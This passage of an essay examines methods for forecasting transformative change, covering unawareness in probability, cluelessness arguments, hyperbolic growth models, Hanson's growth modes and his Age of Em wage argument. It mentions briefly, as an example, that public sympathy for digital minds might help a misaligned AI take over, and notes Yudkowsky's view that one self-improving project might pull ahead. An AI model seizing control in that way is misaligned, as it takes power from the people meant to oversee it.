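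Popper's conclusion is also ambiguous. It may be impossible to know all the important developments in future history but still possible to know some of them. A discovery might prevent any given development, but this only rules out certainty. Someone who gives a development a 70% chance has already allowed for being wrong, and Popper's argument does not show that her estimate has no basis.

In *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, Sandberg (2021) argued that Popper's critique goes too far. He also discussed how people studying macrohistory, the search for large patterns across societies, could make claims that evidence could refute. Popper doubted that this was possible because human history is a single process, and watching one caterpillar, however carefully, does not help anyone predict that it will turn into a butterfly.

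However, some parts of history have happened more than once. People in the Americas had almost no contact with Eurasia for more than ten thousand years, yet both populations developed farming, cities and writing. A historian who knew only Eurasia and claimed that farming societies tend to build cities could have tested that claim on the Americas and been proved wrong. This supports Sandberg on the past. But nobody can test a claim about what follows the arrival of superintelligence in this way, because we have not yet seen it happen even once.

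### Laws, trends and the far future

Vaden Masrani, a machine-learning researcher, draws on Popper to argue against longtermism, the view that what matters most about our actions is their effect on the very distant future. Max Daniel of the Future of Humanity Institute had argued that predicting the effects of AI is harder than predicting climate change but not a different kind of problem. In *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, Masrani replies that climate forecasts are based on universal physical laws, while forecasts of superintelligence extrapolate trends that can stop. We can predict that Halley's Comet will return in 2061, but he calls the prediction that artificial general intelligence will arrive within fifty years "completely nonsensical".

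Masrani's contrast between climate forecasts and predictions about artificial general intelligence is too sharp. The temperature in 2100 depends on how much carbon people emit, which depends partly on what they invent. Climate scientists therefore make a separate forecast for each of several emission paths. They can use physical laws to estimate roughly how much warming each path would bring, but not to predict which path people will take. Climate forecasts thus involve both the kind of prediction that Masrani trusts and the kind he rejects. The prediction about artificial general intelligence concerns a capability, as the early predictions of television did, so it isn't nonsense, though it may be badly supported.

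Masrani has a stronger case against the numbers that longtermists use. One well-known paper multiplies centuries by lives per century in six scenarios and gets between 10¹⁴ and 10⁴⁵ future lives. He thinks this mistakenly assumes that a trend will go on forever. The multiplication is harmless if each scenario is only a conditional forecast. But anyone who wants to act on the totals must say how likely each scenario is, and that likelihood depends on what people discover and how they use it.

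### Probabilities for what nobody has thought of

People who state probabilities face a practical version of Popper's problem. Steele and Stefánsson count a person as aware of a possibility only if she could take it into account in her decision without more evidence or reflection, so unawareness covers ordinary oversights as well as missing concepts. They describe a conservationist who is deciding whether to release a moth to eat an invasive cactus. She considers only whether the moth will eat the cactus, and overlooks that it might also eat native plants and become a pest itself. When Australians released such a moth in the 1920s, it destroyed the cactus, but some of the country's other attempts at biological pest control ended badly.

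Standard models of knowledge have trouble representing unawareness at all. They treat a proposition as a set of possible worlds, and assume that people know whatever is true in every world. Elliott (2018), in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief*, responds to a proof by the economists Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini that such models have no room for unawareness if three plausible conditions hold:

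- someone who is unaware of a thing doesn't know it, and doesn't know that she doesn't know it;
- nobody knows, of a particular thing, that she is unaware of it;
- someone who is unaware of a thing is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Suppose Ada is unaware that wheels exist. By the third condition, she is also unaware of this unawareness, so by the first, she doesn't know that she doesn't know she is unaware of wheels. But by the second condition, nobody ever knows that she is unaware of a particular thing, so Ada doesn't know she is unaware of wheels in any possible world. The model then implies that she knows that she doesn't know this, which is a contradiction. Elliott defends a model that separates what a person explicitly believes and is aware of from the information that her beliefs contain.

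The same difficulty affects Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities. The rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood (how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true), then rescales the results to add up to 1. This requires a complete list of hypotheses. The usual fix is to add a catch-all hypothesis, "something I have not thought of", but nobody knows its likelihood.

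In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity implied. Suppose an astronomer gives a 60% chance to an unseen planet, 30% to a belt of dust near the Sun and 10% to the catch-all. She then makes an observation that had a 2% chance if there was a planet and a 1% chance if there was dust. If *q* is its chance under the catch-all, the new probability of a planet is

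(0.6 × 0.02)/(0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × *q*).

This is 80% if *q* is 0 and 18% if *q* is 0.5. She has no way to choose *q*, because it is an average over theories she hasn't thought of. The explanation turned out to be general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, and nobody in 1859 could have worked out what it implied for Mercury. She can still say that a planet is now four times as likely as dust, since *q* doesn't affect that ratio.

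A record of past surprises can help her set the catch-all's initial probability. If four of her last twenty lists left out what happened, 20% is a sensible starting point. But she can't get likelihoods from the record, and it may be a poor guide to a future in which surprises are more common.

### Making room for a new possibility

When someone thinks of a new possibility, she has to take probability from the old ones. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this, called reverse Bayesianism, under which the old possibilities keep the same ratios to one another. For example, a forecaster in 1850 who has never heard of electric motors might wonder what will carry most passengers in cities fifty years later. If she then learns about electric motors and gives them a 20% chance, under this rule she cuts each of her earlier probabilities by a fifth.

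| Source of power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Horses | 50% | 40% |
| Steam | 30% | 24% |
| Compressed air | 20% | 16% |
| Electricity | not considered | 20% |

Each old probability falls by a fifth, so horses remain two and a half times as likely as compressed air. If she later ruled out electricity, ordinary Bayesian updating would take her back to 50%, 30% and 20%, which explains the rule's name. The rule doesn't determine how much probability she should give electricity.

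Steele and Stefánsson reject the rule as a general requirement of rationality, because a new idea can also be evidence about the old ones. In one example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after telling you she had to work late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. An affair now seems much less likely, even compared with the possibility that they are just good friends.

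Suppose you had given a 5% chance to an affair and 95% to friendship. You thought the visit and the lie had a 40% chance if they were having an affair and 1% if they were friends, so your probability of an affair rose to 68%. The idea of a party makes the same events more likely if they are friends. If that chance is really 5%, the probability of an affair falls to 30%. Under reverse Bayesianism, an affair would have stayed about twice as likely as friendship, but it is now less than half as likely.

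A defender of the rule could say that the party is only a new way for the two to be friends, not a separate possibility. That may be right, but people can't always tell whether a new idea falls inside one of their old categories or outside them all. The forecaster of 1850 has the same problem. Electric motors might replace steam on rails without replacing horses on ordinary streets, and then learning about them should change the ratio between the probabilities of horses and steam. Someone who ranks only the scenarios she has thought of therefore can't assume that their order will stay the same when she thinks of another.

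Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can expect to become aware of new ideas, even though they can't foresee which ones. They say a person's present probabilities should match the average of those she expects to have after her awareness grows. By the same rule, the swings in the Andromeda forecasts were a sign of overconfidence. The rule is useful for long-range forecasting if she has enough experience of being surprised to estimate that average.

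### Whether unawareness makes good intentions useless

Impartial altruists want to do what is best for everyone their actions affect, however distant in space or time. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that they cannot compare their options on this basis, because they are unaware of too many of the consequences. His later summary, *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026), gives the argument three premises:

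1. To prefer one action for its total consequences, an altruist needs a reason to expect that an idealised version of herself, able to add up all those consequences, would rate it higher.
2. If her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no such reason, nor any reason to expect the two actions to come out equal.
3. Our understanding of every action's total consequences is that coarse.

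If the premises are true, impartial altruism never gives anyone a reason to choose one action over another. DiGiovanni adds that other reasons, such as honesty and compassion, still apply.

DiGiovanni represents an altruist's vague beliefs by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Suppose an action does 10 units of good in one scenario and 10 units of harm in another, and her evidence lets her consider either scenario four times as likely as the other. The action's expected value is then +6 under one distribution and −6 under another. He counts one action as better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set, so she can't say whether this action is better than doing nothing.

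The catch-all makes the set very wide. One of his examples is a campaign for the welfare of digital minds. A supporter may realise that public sympathy could make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over. To work out what this suggests about the considerations she hasn't thought of, she would need to know how she finds such ideas. People tend to notice ideas that interest them, that their friends discuss or that make taking action look good, so the ideas they know about are a sample biased in a direction they can't determine.

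The philosopher William MacAskill and others have replied that the unknown good and bad effects cancel out in expectation. DiGiovanni answers that becoming aware of a new effect should change our beliefs about the rest, which breaks the symmetry. This answer isn't enough by itself, because if we know nothing about how a coin is weighted, we can give heads a 50% chance even though each toss will change our estimate. His case is stronger if we have already seen many tosses and no one agrees on how to interpret them. Altruists who have repeatedly revised their plans are like people who have seen many tosses.

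Another critic, Richard Ngo, objects that people are unaware of many things in ordinary decisions too, and we don't call those decisions arbitrary. DiGiovanni replies that the answer to an ordinary question stays the same however we fill in the missing details. If the aim is to stay dry, taking an umbrella on a wet day makes sense on almost any reasonable assumption. DiGiovanni thinks no action makes sense across such a wide range of assumptions when the aim is to improve the whole future.

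Jim Buhler looks for an exception in *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026). He begins with a case where an altruist can surely be justified in not pressing a button that would certainly cause a catastrophe, then gradually makes the case more realistic. If the preference stops being justified, it should be possible to find the step where that happens. He leaves open whether such a preference is justified in any real-life choice.

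Ben West suggests in *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (2026) that unawareness is better understood as a limit on computation. A person may have all the relevant facts without having combined them, so hearing a new argument is like receiving the result of a calculation she hadn't done. This account fits the surprise party well but not the electron, which physicists in 1800 could not have discovered by thinking harder about what they already knew.

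The Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of the argument in August 2026, which Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report drew 76 essays. The winner, Elliott Thornley, accepted the set of distributions for the sake of argument and tried to show that some preferences are justified anyway. Suppose the set contains two distributions and an altruist has three options:

| Option | Expected value under the first distribution | Expected value under the second |
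|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −10 |
| B | −10 | 10 |
| C | −1 | −1 |

Neither A nor B is better than C under both distributions. But tossing a coin to choose between A and B has an expected value of 0 under both, so it beats C by DiGiovanni's own standard. More generally, if an action isn't the best under any distribution in the set, some random mixture of the others usually beats it under all of them. Thornley thought that altruists could rule out some actions this way and then choose one that is uniquely best under at least one distribution. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, found the argument interesting but replied that such an action may look terrible under the other distributions. He also doubted that people could tell which actions can be ruled out and which are uniquely best under some distribution.

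Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objected that a single distribution can overturn a verdict that follows from all the others. He suggested measuring how strongly an action is favoured, for instance by taking the difference between the midpoints of two actions' ranges of expected value and dividing it by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. If the ranges run from −1 to 9 and from −4 to 4, the result is 4/9 in favour of the first action. Clifton thought the edges of the ranges were too vague to give a useful answer. Vinding's measure avoids the sudden change from a clear verdict to none, but an altruist would still have to decide how wide the ranges are, which is what the dispute is about.

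Aldred and Tremlett report that the competition did not significantly change the judges' minds. That is weak evidence for the argument, because DiGiovanni was one of the three judges and had credited Clifton with some of the argument's key points.

DiGiovanni's argument, even if correct, doesn't rule out all forecasts about a transformed world. It concerns the total value of an action's consequences, so a single overlooked effect could reverse the answer. Someone who wants to know only whether several competing powers will remain after the transformation can ignore every effect that doesn't bear on that question. DiGiovanni himself trusts intuitive judgements where people understand the mechanisms well and have a record of success in similar cases.

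He also suggests a way for people who want to forecast civilisation after superintelligence to test their methods. They could try the methods in fields where researchers have made unexpected and important discoveries at different rates, and see which ones still work as those discoveries become more frequent.

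## Extending trends through a transformation

In 1960, three researchers in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois published a formula for world population that becomes infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, had fitted it to 24 estimates of the population between the time of Christ and 1958:

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99,

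where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the date in years. The formula typically missed the estimates by about 7%, which is impressive over two thousand years.

In exponential growth, each doubling takes the same time, but under this formula the population doubles each time about half the time left until 2026 passes, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite number of years. In most species, crowding slows growth because animals compete for food. Von Foerster and colleagues reasoned that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at keeping its members alive. They therefore let the growth rate rise with population, and the data suggested that it rose almost in proportion.

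They were partly joking, as the choice of date suggests. Their forecast also described only what would happen if growth continued as before, and they used it to argue for smaller families. The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion |

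At the start of October 2026, six weeks before the predicted date, the formula gave a world population of about 1.4 trillion, while the actual population was about 8.3 billion.

The population's growth rate fell below the formula's prediction long before the population itself did. Under the formula, annual growth is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, or 1.7% in 1968, 1.9% in 1975 and 3.7% in 2000. Actual growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved, according to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), an essay for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It fell below the formula's rate around the mid-1970s. But by then the population was above the formula's figure, and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds that it was still above it in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. Anyone who checked only the population would have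 thought the forecast was succeeding nearly twenty years after growth had fallen below the predicted rate.

A later model by the economist Michael Kremer, which Sandberg describes in his survey, helps explain both the long fit and its end. Kremer assumed that more people have more ideas, so technology *A* improves at a rate proportional to the population *L*:

*A*′ = *B* · *L* · *A*,

where *B* is a constant and the dash means the rate of change. He also assumed that the population grows until output per person is only enough to live on. Better technology then supports more people, who improve technology faster, and the result is

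*L*′ = *c* · *L*²,

where *c* is another constant. This is almost the same curve as the one from 1960. But in the twentieth century, output per person rose far above subsistence and richer parents had fewer children. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues that this broke the loop in which more people led to more technology and so to more people.

A forecaster in 1960 could have suspected this, because birth rates had already fallen in industrial countries. She could have used those countries as a guide to the rest of the world, much as astronomers study older stars to learn about the Sun's future. She could not have seen it in the world total, because its growth was still speeding up.

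The curve even gave false reassurance. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have used it to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They thought they could do it to within about 10. The convergence of these estimates shows only that the data had stayed near the curve so far, though it looks like progress toward the truth.

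### Error bars for steady progress

Extending a trend works much better when the process behind it continues. Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested this in *How predictable is technological progress?* using the costs of 66 technologies. They kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen, which ranged from transistors to Japanese beer.

They modelled the logarithm of a technology's cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

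*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ.

Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a steady amount *μ*, which is negative if costs are falling, plus a random shock *n*. The shocks are permanent, so a bad year raises all later costs. The forecast extends the average of the last *m* yearly changes into the future.

Such a forecast goes wrong in two ways. Future shocks pile up, and the forecaster has misjudged the steady change because she estimated it from a short record. If *τ* is the number of years ahead and we measure the error in units of one year's typical shock, the expected squared error is

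((*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3)) · (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

The *τ* comes from the shocks and the *τ*²/*m* from the misjudged trend. The fraction in front accounts for the size of the shocks also being estimated, and it is close to 1 for long records. Without the fraction, a forecast 20 years ahead from five yearly changes has an expected squared error of 20 + 80 = 100. The typical error is then ten times the typical yearly shock, mostly because of the misjudged trend. With 33 yearly changes, the squared error is about 32, so the typical error is nearly halved. The misjudged trend adds more error than the shocks when the forecast reaches further ahead than the record goes back.

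Farmer and Lafond then made 6,391 forecasts from past dates, each using only five yearly changes and looking up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large. Costs that had just risen or fallen unusually fast tended to do so again the next year. When they allowed for this with one extra number, set at 0.63 for every technology, the predicted errors matched the real ones well.

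This result is good, but not quite as good as it looks. They chose 0.63 because it made the errors match. Averaging the estimates from individual technologies gave about 0.25, which their test rejected. They also used the full records to decide which technologies to keep, and excluded nuclear power because its costs had risen. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known to do that. There were also signs that progress tended to be slower than predicted in forecasts more than 11 years ahead.

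One forecast for solar panels gave a probability of about 5% that a panel would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013, when the price was 82 cents per watt. The formula behind it gives a median 2030 price of about 15 cents per watt, with a 95% range from roughly 2 cents to $1.20. A planner can use even a range this wide if they know how wide it is.

Error bars of this kind assume no regime shift, because the formula treats the steady change and the size of the shocks as constant. Some of the 53 technologies did change course, and Farmer and Lafond point out that the observed errors include the effect of those changes. The error bars therefore cover breaks like the ones in those records, which nearly all come from modern industrial economies. More data always makes the error bars narrower, but a forecaster can't learn from a long record without breaks how large a break would be. Hanson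 estimates that world output doubled every 900 years in the farming era. Someone who extended that trend from 1700 would have expected output to grow by about 26% by 2000. In Hanson's data, it grew 37-fold between 1900 and 2000 alone.

### Growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson tried to get around this problem by using the breaks as data. He described two million years of world output as a few growth modes, each with its own fixed doubling time. He fitted the modes in two ways. One adds them up as if they were separate economies growing side by side. The other, which he prefers, lets the modes help or displace one another, so the change from farming to industry is slow and still under way.

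| Mode | Doubling time if modes are separate | Doubling time if modes interact |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Early industry | 58 years | no separate mode |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Next mode (inferred) | 0.05 to 4 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

To infer the next mode, Hanson assumed that each change of mode speeds up growth by a factor drawn from the same distribution. In the preferred model, farming grew about 246 times as fast as foraging, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. He took a third factor from animal evolution. Foraging populations grew about 152 times as fast as the largest animal brains, which had doubled in size every 34 million years. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives the range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next mode's doubling time.

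Hanson's estimate of the economy's next doubling time depends heavily on how he calculates it. In June 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends* put it between one month and four years. His 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, gives a week to a month. In it he says that the economy doubles every 15 years and that the past speed-ups were 60-fold and 250-fold, but those figures would give three weeks to three months. The shorter range fits a current doubling time of about six years, as in the older model.

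The date is even less certain. If the industrial mode ended after as much growth as the farming or foraging mode had produced, the next transition would have come in 1976 or 1996. The comparison with brain growth gives 2072. Counting the growth slightly differently gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

Hanson tested his models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The version with separate modes predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, compared with 37-fold growth in his data. The version he prefers predicted only 22-fold growth, because it put the main change to industry in 2060 instead of 2020.

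Recent growth provides another test of his preferred version, in which the old and new modes contribute equally in 2020 and the growth rate at that point is the average of theirs. The economy should then have been doubling about every 12.5 years. *Hyperbolic growth*, an essay that lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0, gives 15 years for the doubling that ended in 1975, 20 for the next and more than 20 since. Growth slowed when the model predicted it would speed up, which is evidence against the 6.3-year doubling time and so against the forecast of doublings every two weeks.

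### Growth that speeds itself up

Other modellers see one long acceleration instead of separate modes. A simple version, which Sandberg also discusses, is

*X*′ = *g* · *X*^*φ*,

where *X* is the size of the economy or the stock of knowledge and *g* is a constant. If *φ* is exactly 1, growth is exponential and can go on forever. If *φ* is even slightly above 1, *X* becomes infinite after

1/((*φ* − 1) · *r*)

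years, where *r* is the present growth rate. With growth of 3% a year, that is 33 years if *φ* is 2, 67 years if it is 1.5, and 333 years if it is 1.1. A small error in *φ* can therefore move the date by centuries.

Economists usually choose equations that keep growth finite. Sandberg objects that a model can describe the present and near future well even if it breaks down later. It is also odd to treat steady growth as the natural assumption, since this equation produces it only when *φ* is exactly 1.

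Roodman added random shocks to a model of this type, so it gives probabilities instead of a single path. He fitted it to estimates of gross world product (the total output of all countries) since at least 10,000 BCE. In the latest version, Roodman (2026) finds that an explosion to infinity is "all but inevitable", with a median date of 2047.

He also reports that most of the past observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. If the model were calibrated, only a fifth of them should fall there. The recorded path is smoother than the model's shocks imply, possibly because the early figures are reconstructions, which may leave out much of the real variation.

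In the first version of the paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) calls infinite output implausible and shows that it disappears if the model includes natural resources. The economy can then explode and afterwards collapse. He also concedes that a model with several variables might better reproduce the stable growth of recent decades. He concludes that the world economy tends towards instability over the long run and that the range of credible futures is wide. The model supports that conclusion much better than it supports the specific date of 2047.

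Similar curves have given other dates. Hanson fitted a hyperbola to world output, and it reached infinity in 2004. Johansen and Sornette (2000) used population and economic data in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* and got 2052, give or take 10 years. Von Foerster and colleagues had given their date a margin of only 5.5 years. These margins cover the uncertainty in fitting the curve but not the chance that it is the wrong curve.

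Johansen and Sornette interpret the infinity as a sign that the system will change to a new regime. On this reading, the curve gives a rough date by which the old pattern has to end. A forecaster can't use it to predict whether growth will then level off, collapse or continue in some other form. The old pattern can also end long before that date, as it did when the population's growth rate fell below the 1960 curve about half a century before 2026.

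### What two or three cases can support

Suppose Hanson is right that every speed-up comes from the same distribution. If the past two were 60-fold and 250-fold, the next is equally likely to be the smallest, the middle or the largest of the three, so the chance that it falls between 60 and 250 is one in three. Counting brain growth as a third case raises the chance of landing inside the past range to one in two. Hanson would need 19 past speed-ups to reach 90%. All these figures assume that there will be another speed-up.

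The data on the early cases are also weak. For the period before 10,000 BCE, Hanson used just two population estimates, about ten thousand people two million years ago and about half a million people 750,000 years ago. Nobody has measured output for most of history, so the economic historian Bradford DeLong calculated it from population, assuming a simple relationship between the two. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson admits that the data on foraging and early farming are "pretty poor", though he thinks better evidence about those eras could test his claim that growth within them was steady. A modeller in the online discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity* doubted that elaborate mathematics gives more insight than informal argument when the data are this bad.

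The dispute between separate growth modes and continuous acceleration depends on the quality of the data. Hanson's models with separate modes missed the data by less than 2% on average, while his hyperbola, which represents continuous acceleration, missed by 10%. But the models with modes have more adjustable parameters, so they should fit better. If growth accelerated continuously, there were no separate transitions to use as a reference class.

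Forecasters also choose which curve to extend. Alexander Chislenko, another contributor to the 1998 exchange about Vinge's claim, recalled that people had first watched the population explosion, then energy use, then expansion into space, and then computer memory and speed. Each time a curve slowed, they moved to another. He thought it natural that people pay most attention to whatever is about to peak, because that is where the excitement is. If he is right, the curves people choose to extend are more likely than others to be near their peak, and forecasts based on them will tend to be too high.

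The move from population to world output fits his description. Hanson reasonably defends it on the grounds that population was a good measure of human abilities until about a century ago, when wealth began to grow faster than population. But he switched after the population forecast had started to fail. Even if forecasters agree to use output, they have to decide which part of the record to extend. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear whether to give more weight to the long acceleration or to the recent slowdown.

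### Past transitions or a model of the next one

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about how to forecast a radical transformation. Hanson wanted to start from past transitions, and Yudkowsky from what would cause the new one.

Hanson's best argument is that nobody can check a causal model of something that has never happened. Whoever builds the model decides which causes matter, and a story about self-improving machines can seem convincing without having been tested. Even with two centuries of hindsight, economists still do not fully understand how or why the Industrial Revolution began, so we should be wary of anyone who claims to have worked out the next transition in advance. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson accepts that it would be foolish to be confident that every past pattern will continue, but thinks it "pretty foolish to ignore the patterns we see".

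Yudkowsky's best argument is that past cases are a guide to a new one only if similar causes produce it. Tools and institutions improved enormously as people went from foraging to farming to factory work, but the brains of the people inventing them stayed about the same. If machines can redesign the minds that do the inventing, one of the things that stayed constant through all the past growth will change, and the old growth rates may be a poor guide to what follows. He can also question whether economic transitions are the right reference class. Another candidate is the evolution of humans from other apes, in which a brain about three times the size of a chimpanzee's made a far larger difference than its size would suggest.

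Hanson had partly answered this in 1998. He pointed out that computers had been making engineers more capable for decades, but progress in computer chips had not accelerated, because the design problems had also become harder. This is evidence that such a loop can be weak, but it doesn't show how strong the loop would be if machines did all the work.

The two methods also lead to different forecasts of who would benefit. Hanson expected growth to speed up across the whole economy, as it had before, with many firms and machines taking part. Yudkowsky thought a single project might pull far ahead of everyone else.

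Hanson also uses a causal model. The past transitions he studies suggest how large the next speed-up might be, but not what would cause it. He reasons that a change confined to one small sector could not. Manufacturing makes up less than 10% of American output, so even if it cost nothing, the resources saved could raise total output by only about a ninth. About two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so he looks for a machine that could replace human labour. People could build such machines much faster than they can raise and train children. The machines would get cheaper as computing did, and faster growth would pay for more research on computers.

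Neither method would have been enough in 1960. Von Foerster and colleagues' causal model, in which cooperation makes larger populations grow faster, left out the effect of wealth on births. A better model would have included that effect, and its author could have checked it against countries where births had already fallen. Past transitions give good reason to doubt that growth must stay near its present rate, but they are a poor way to estimate a new doubling time. That requires knowing which link in the process will change and having evidence about that link.

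Alexander thinks the link to watch is the one between money and researchers. Richer societies no longer have more children, so wealth stopped producing more inventors in the old way. If machines could do research, money could buy more of it directly, and wealth and research might again increase each other. How fast growth would then become depends on how much harder new ideas are to find as the easy ones run out. Researchers can at least partly measure this before any transformation.

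## Applying economics to a world that does not exist

Hanson uses past transitions to estimate how fast the economy might grow after the next one, but they are little help in predicting who would do the work or what those workers would earn. To answer those questions, he assumes that one fact about the world changes and applies ordinary social science to the rest.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) supposes that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run a model of it on a computer before anyone writes other software as capable as a person. He calls such a model an em, short for brain emulation. An em has the memories, skills and habits of the person it came from, but it can run faster or slower than a brain, and anyone with the file and a spare computer can copy it. Hanson works out consequences from the pipes that would cool em cities to how ems would swear. He assumes competitive markets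 and little regulation, partly because they are easier to analyse, and asks what would happen if nobody made a special effort to prevent it.

### From cheap copies to low wages

Hanson first derived his best-known result, that wages would fall to about the cost of computer hardware, two decades earlier in *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994). Hanson imagines there an em who works as a contract lawyer. A lender offers to pay for the hardware to run a copy of her. The original would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy would start with her legal skills and a debt. She agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough to repay the loan and still find life worth living.

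An em lawyer keeps making copies of herself as long as lawyers earn more than the minimum she will accept. The copies compete for legal work, so the wage falls to the lowest pay that any capable em will accept. That minimum then falls too, because ems who accept less get copied more, and lenders look for them because they are the most likely to repay. When another trade pays well, some ems train for it, and wages there fall in the same way.

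In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson describes the resulting wage in words that amount to

*w* = *h* + *T*/*n* + *p*,

where *h* is the cost of running the em's hardware, *T* is the cost of training one em for the job, *n* is the number of trained copies that share this cost, and *p* is whatever extra pay it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the work. Suppose hardware costs $1,000 a year and the repayments on a legal education come to $50,000 a year. A human lawyer has to earn the whole $50,000, but 10,000 copies of one em need only $5 each. Hanson expects almost all wages to be within about a factor of four of the hardware cost once ems of about 1,000 people are competing for jobs and engineers have found about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. In this example, that means less than about $4,000.

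The derivation needs several assumptions.

| Assumption | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| Ems arrive before cheaper software that can do the same work | The software takes the jobs, and ems can't earn their hardware costs |
| Workers multiply faster than factories, land and other capital | More workers need not mean lower wages |
| Some capable ems accept copying at very low pay | Wages stop at the lowest pay that any of them accepts |
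| Ems do not limit their own numbers | A family of copies keeps its trade scarce and well paid |
| No authority restricts copying everywhere | Wages stay higher wherever the limits hold |

The assumption that capital stays fixed while the number of workers grows is easy to miss. In a standard model of production, the wage is proportional to (*K*/*L*)^(1/3), where *K* is the amount of capital and *L* the number of workers. If the number of workers grows a thousandfold while capital stays the same, wages fall to a tenth. If capital also grows a thousandfold, wages don't fall. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* defends the assumption in a similar argument about artificial general intelligence, on the grounds that the world's supply of computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a monumental task. The assumption is plausible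 for the first few years. Over a longer period, cheap workers could also build railways, and the bottleneck might be land or planning permission.

Epoch AI's version also shows that the argument requires only workers that factories can produce quickly and cheaply, not brain scans. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* applies this idea to machine intelligence in general. It finds that machines at first raise human wages by making people more productive, but may later replace people and push wages down as fast as computer prices fall.

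The assumption about restrictions is a forecast about politics. Hanson argues that if one country banned copying, ems would appear in another, and that a high minimum wage would tempt employers to run hidden copies. A global limit would need intrusive surveillance. These are good reasons to expect people to evade national limits, but economics can't show that governments will fail to agree on a global one.

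Even if every assumption holds, supply and demand determine only the price of labour, not whether ems own themselves. Low wages also would not make everyone poor. Hanson expects total wealth to soar, so people who own shares or land could become rich while losing any chance of a job.

### What the critics disputed

The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, accepted the wage argument. In Bet On It's *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he wrote that the idea that wages fall to subsistence had been wrong about humans for centuries, but would finally be right once people could copy minds. He had more objections than points of agreement, and listed them in Bet On It's *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. The most damaging is that Hanson infers how ems would behave from how people behave, while also holding that employers would copy only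 a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan thought employers would pick the most robot-like people available, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, which would make most of Hanson's details roughly the opposite of the truth.

Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that working habits have varied enormously, yet we still understand past workers by analogy with ourselves. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany averaged 68 to 75 hours of work a week. He thought the few hundred most productive people alive were the best guide to ems, and those people are not robot-like.

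Caplan had guessed that at least 90% of the details in Hanson's *Age of Em* were wrong, so Hanson challenged him to check five random pages. Caplan picked out 23 passages and lowered his estimate to 80%. One passage was a claim that nations and cities would merge if most ems lived in a few huge cities. In Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan suggests that robot-like ems might have free-trade zones instead. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson set aside four passages, including two he thought Caplan had misread, and counted 12 disagreements among the other 19, or 63%. Half of the 12 came from Caplan's premise about motivation, that ems would be like robots. Without it, the figure fell to just under a third. Neither man could check the passages against events, so these percentages measure only how far the two economists disagree.

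In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), Scott Alexander reached a similar conclusion from a different premise. Hanson allows for small adjustments to em minds, such as reducing interest in sex. Alexander expected employers to go much further, using targeted stimulants and direct control of the brain's reward centres until ems could think only about their task. Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em* that breaks, wandering thoughts and friendships help make people productive. A wandering mind may notice a problem nobody assigned to it. This is a good reply for the early years, when engineers could make only crude changes. But Hanson's evidence comes from people with unedited brains, so it becomes less relevant as the editing improves.

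Alexander also doubted that ems would come first. He pointed out that engineers seldom copy biology (the first aeroplane did not flap its wings) and that researchers were still struggling to simulate a worm. Hanson had asked AI researchers how far their own fields had come towards human ability in 20 years. They typically said 5 to 10%, from which he inferred that the rest would take two to four centuries. Progress in AI since 2016 has made that estimate look far too long.

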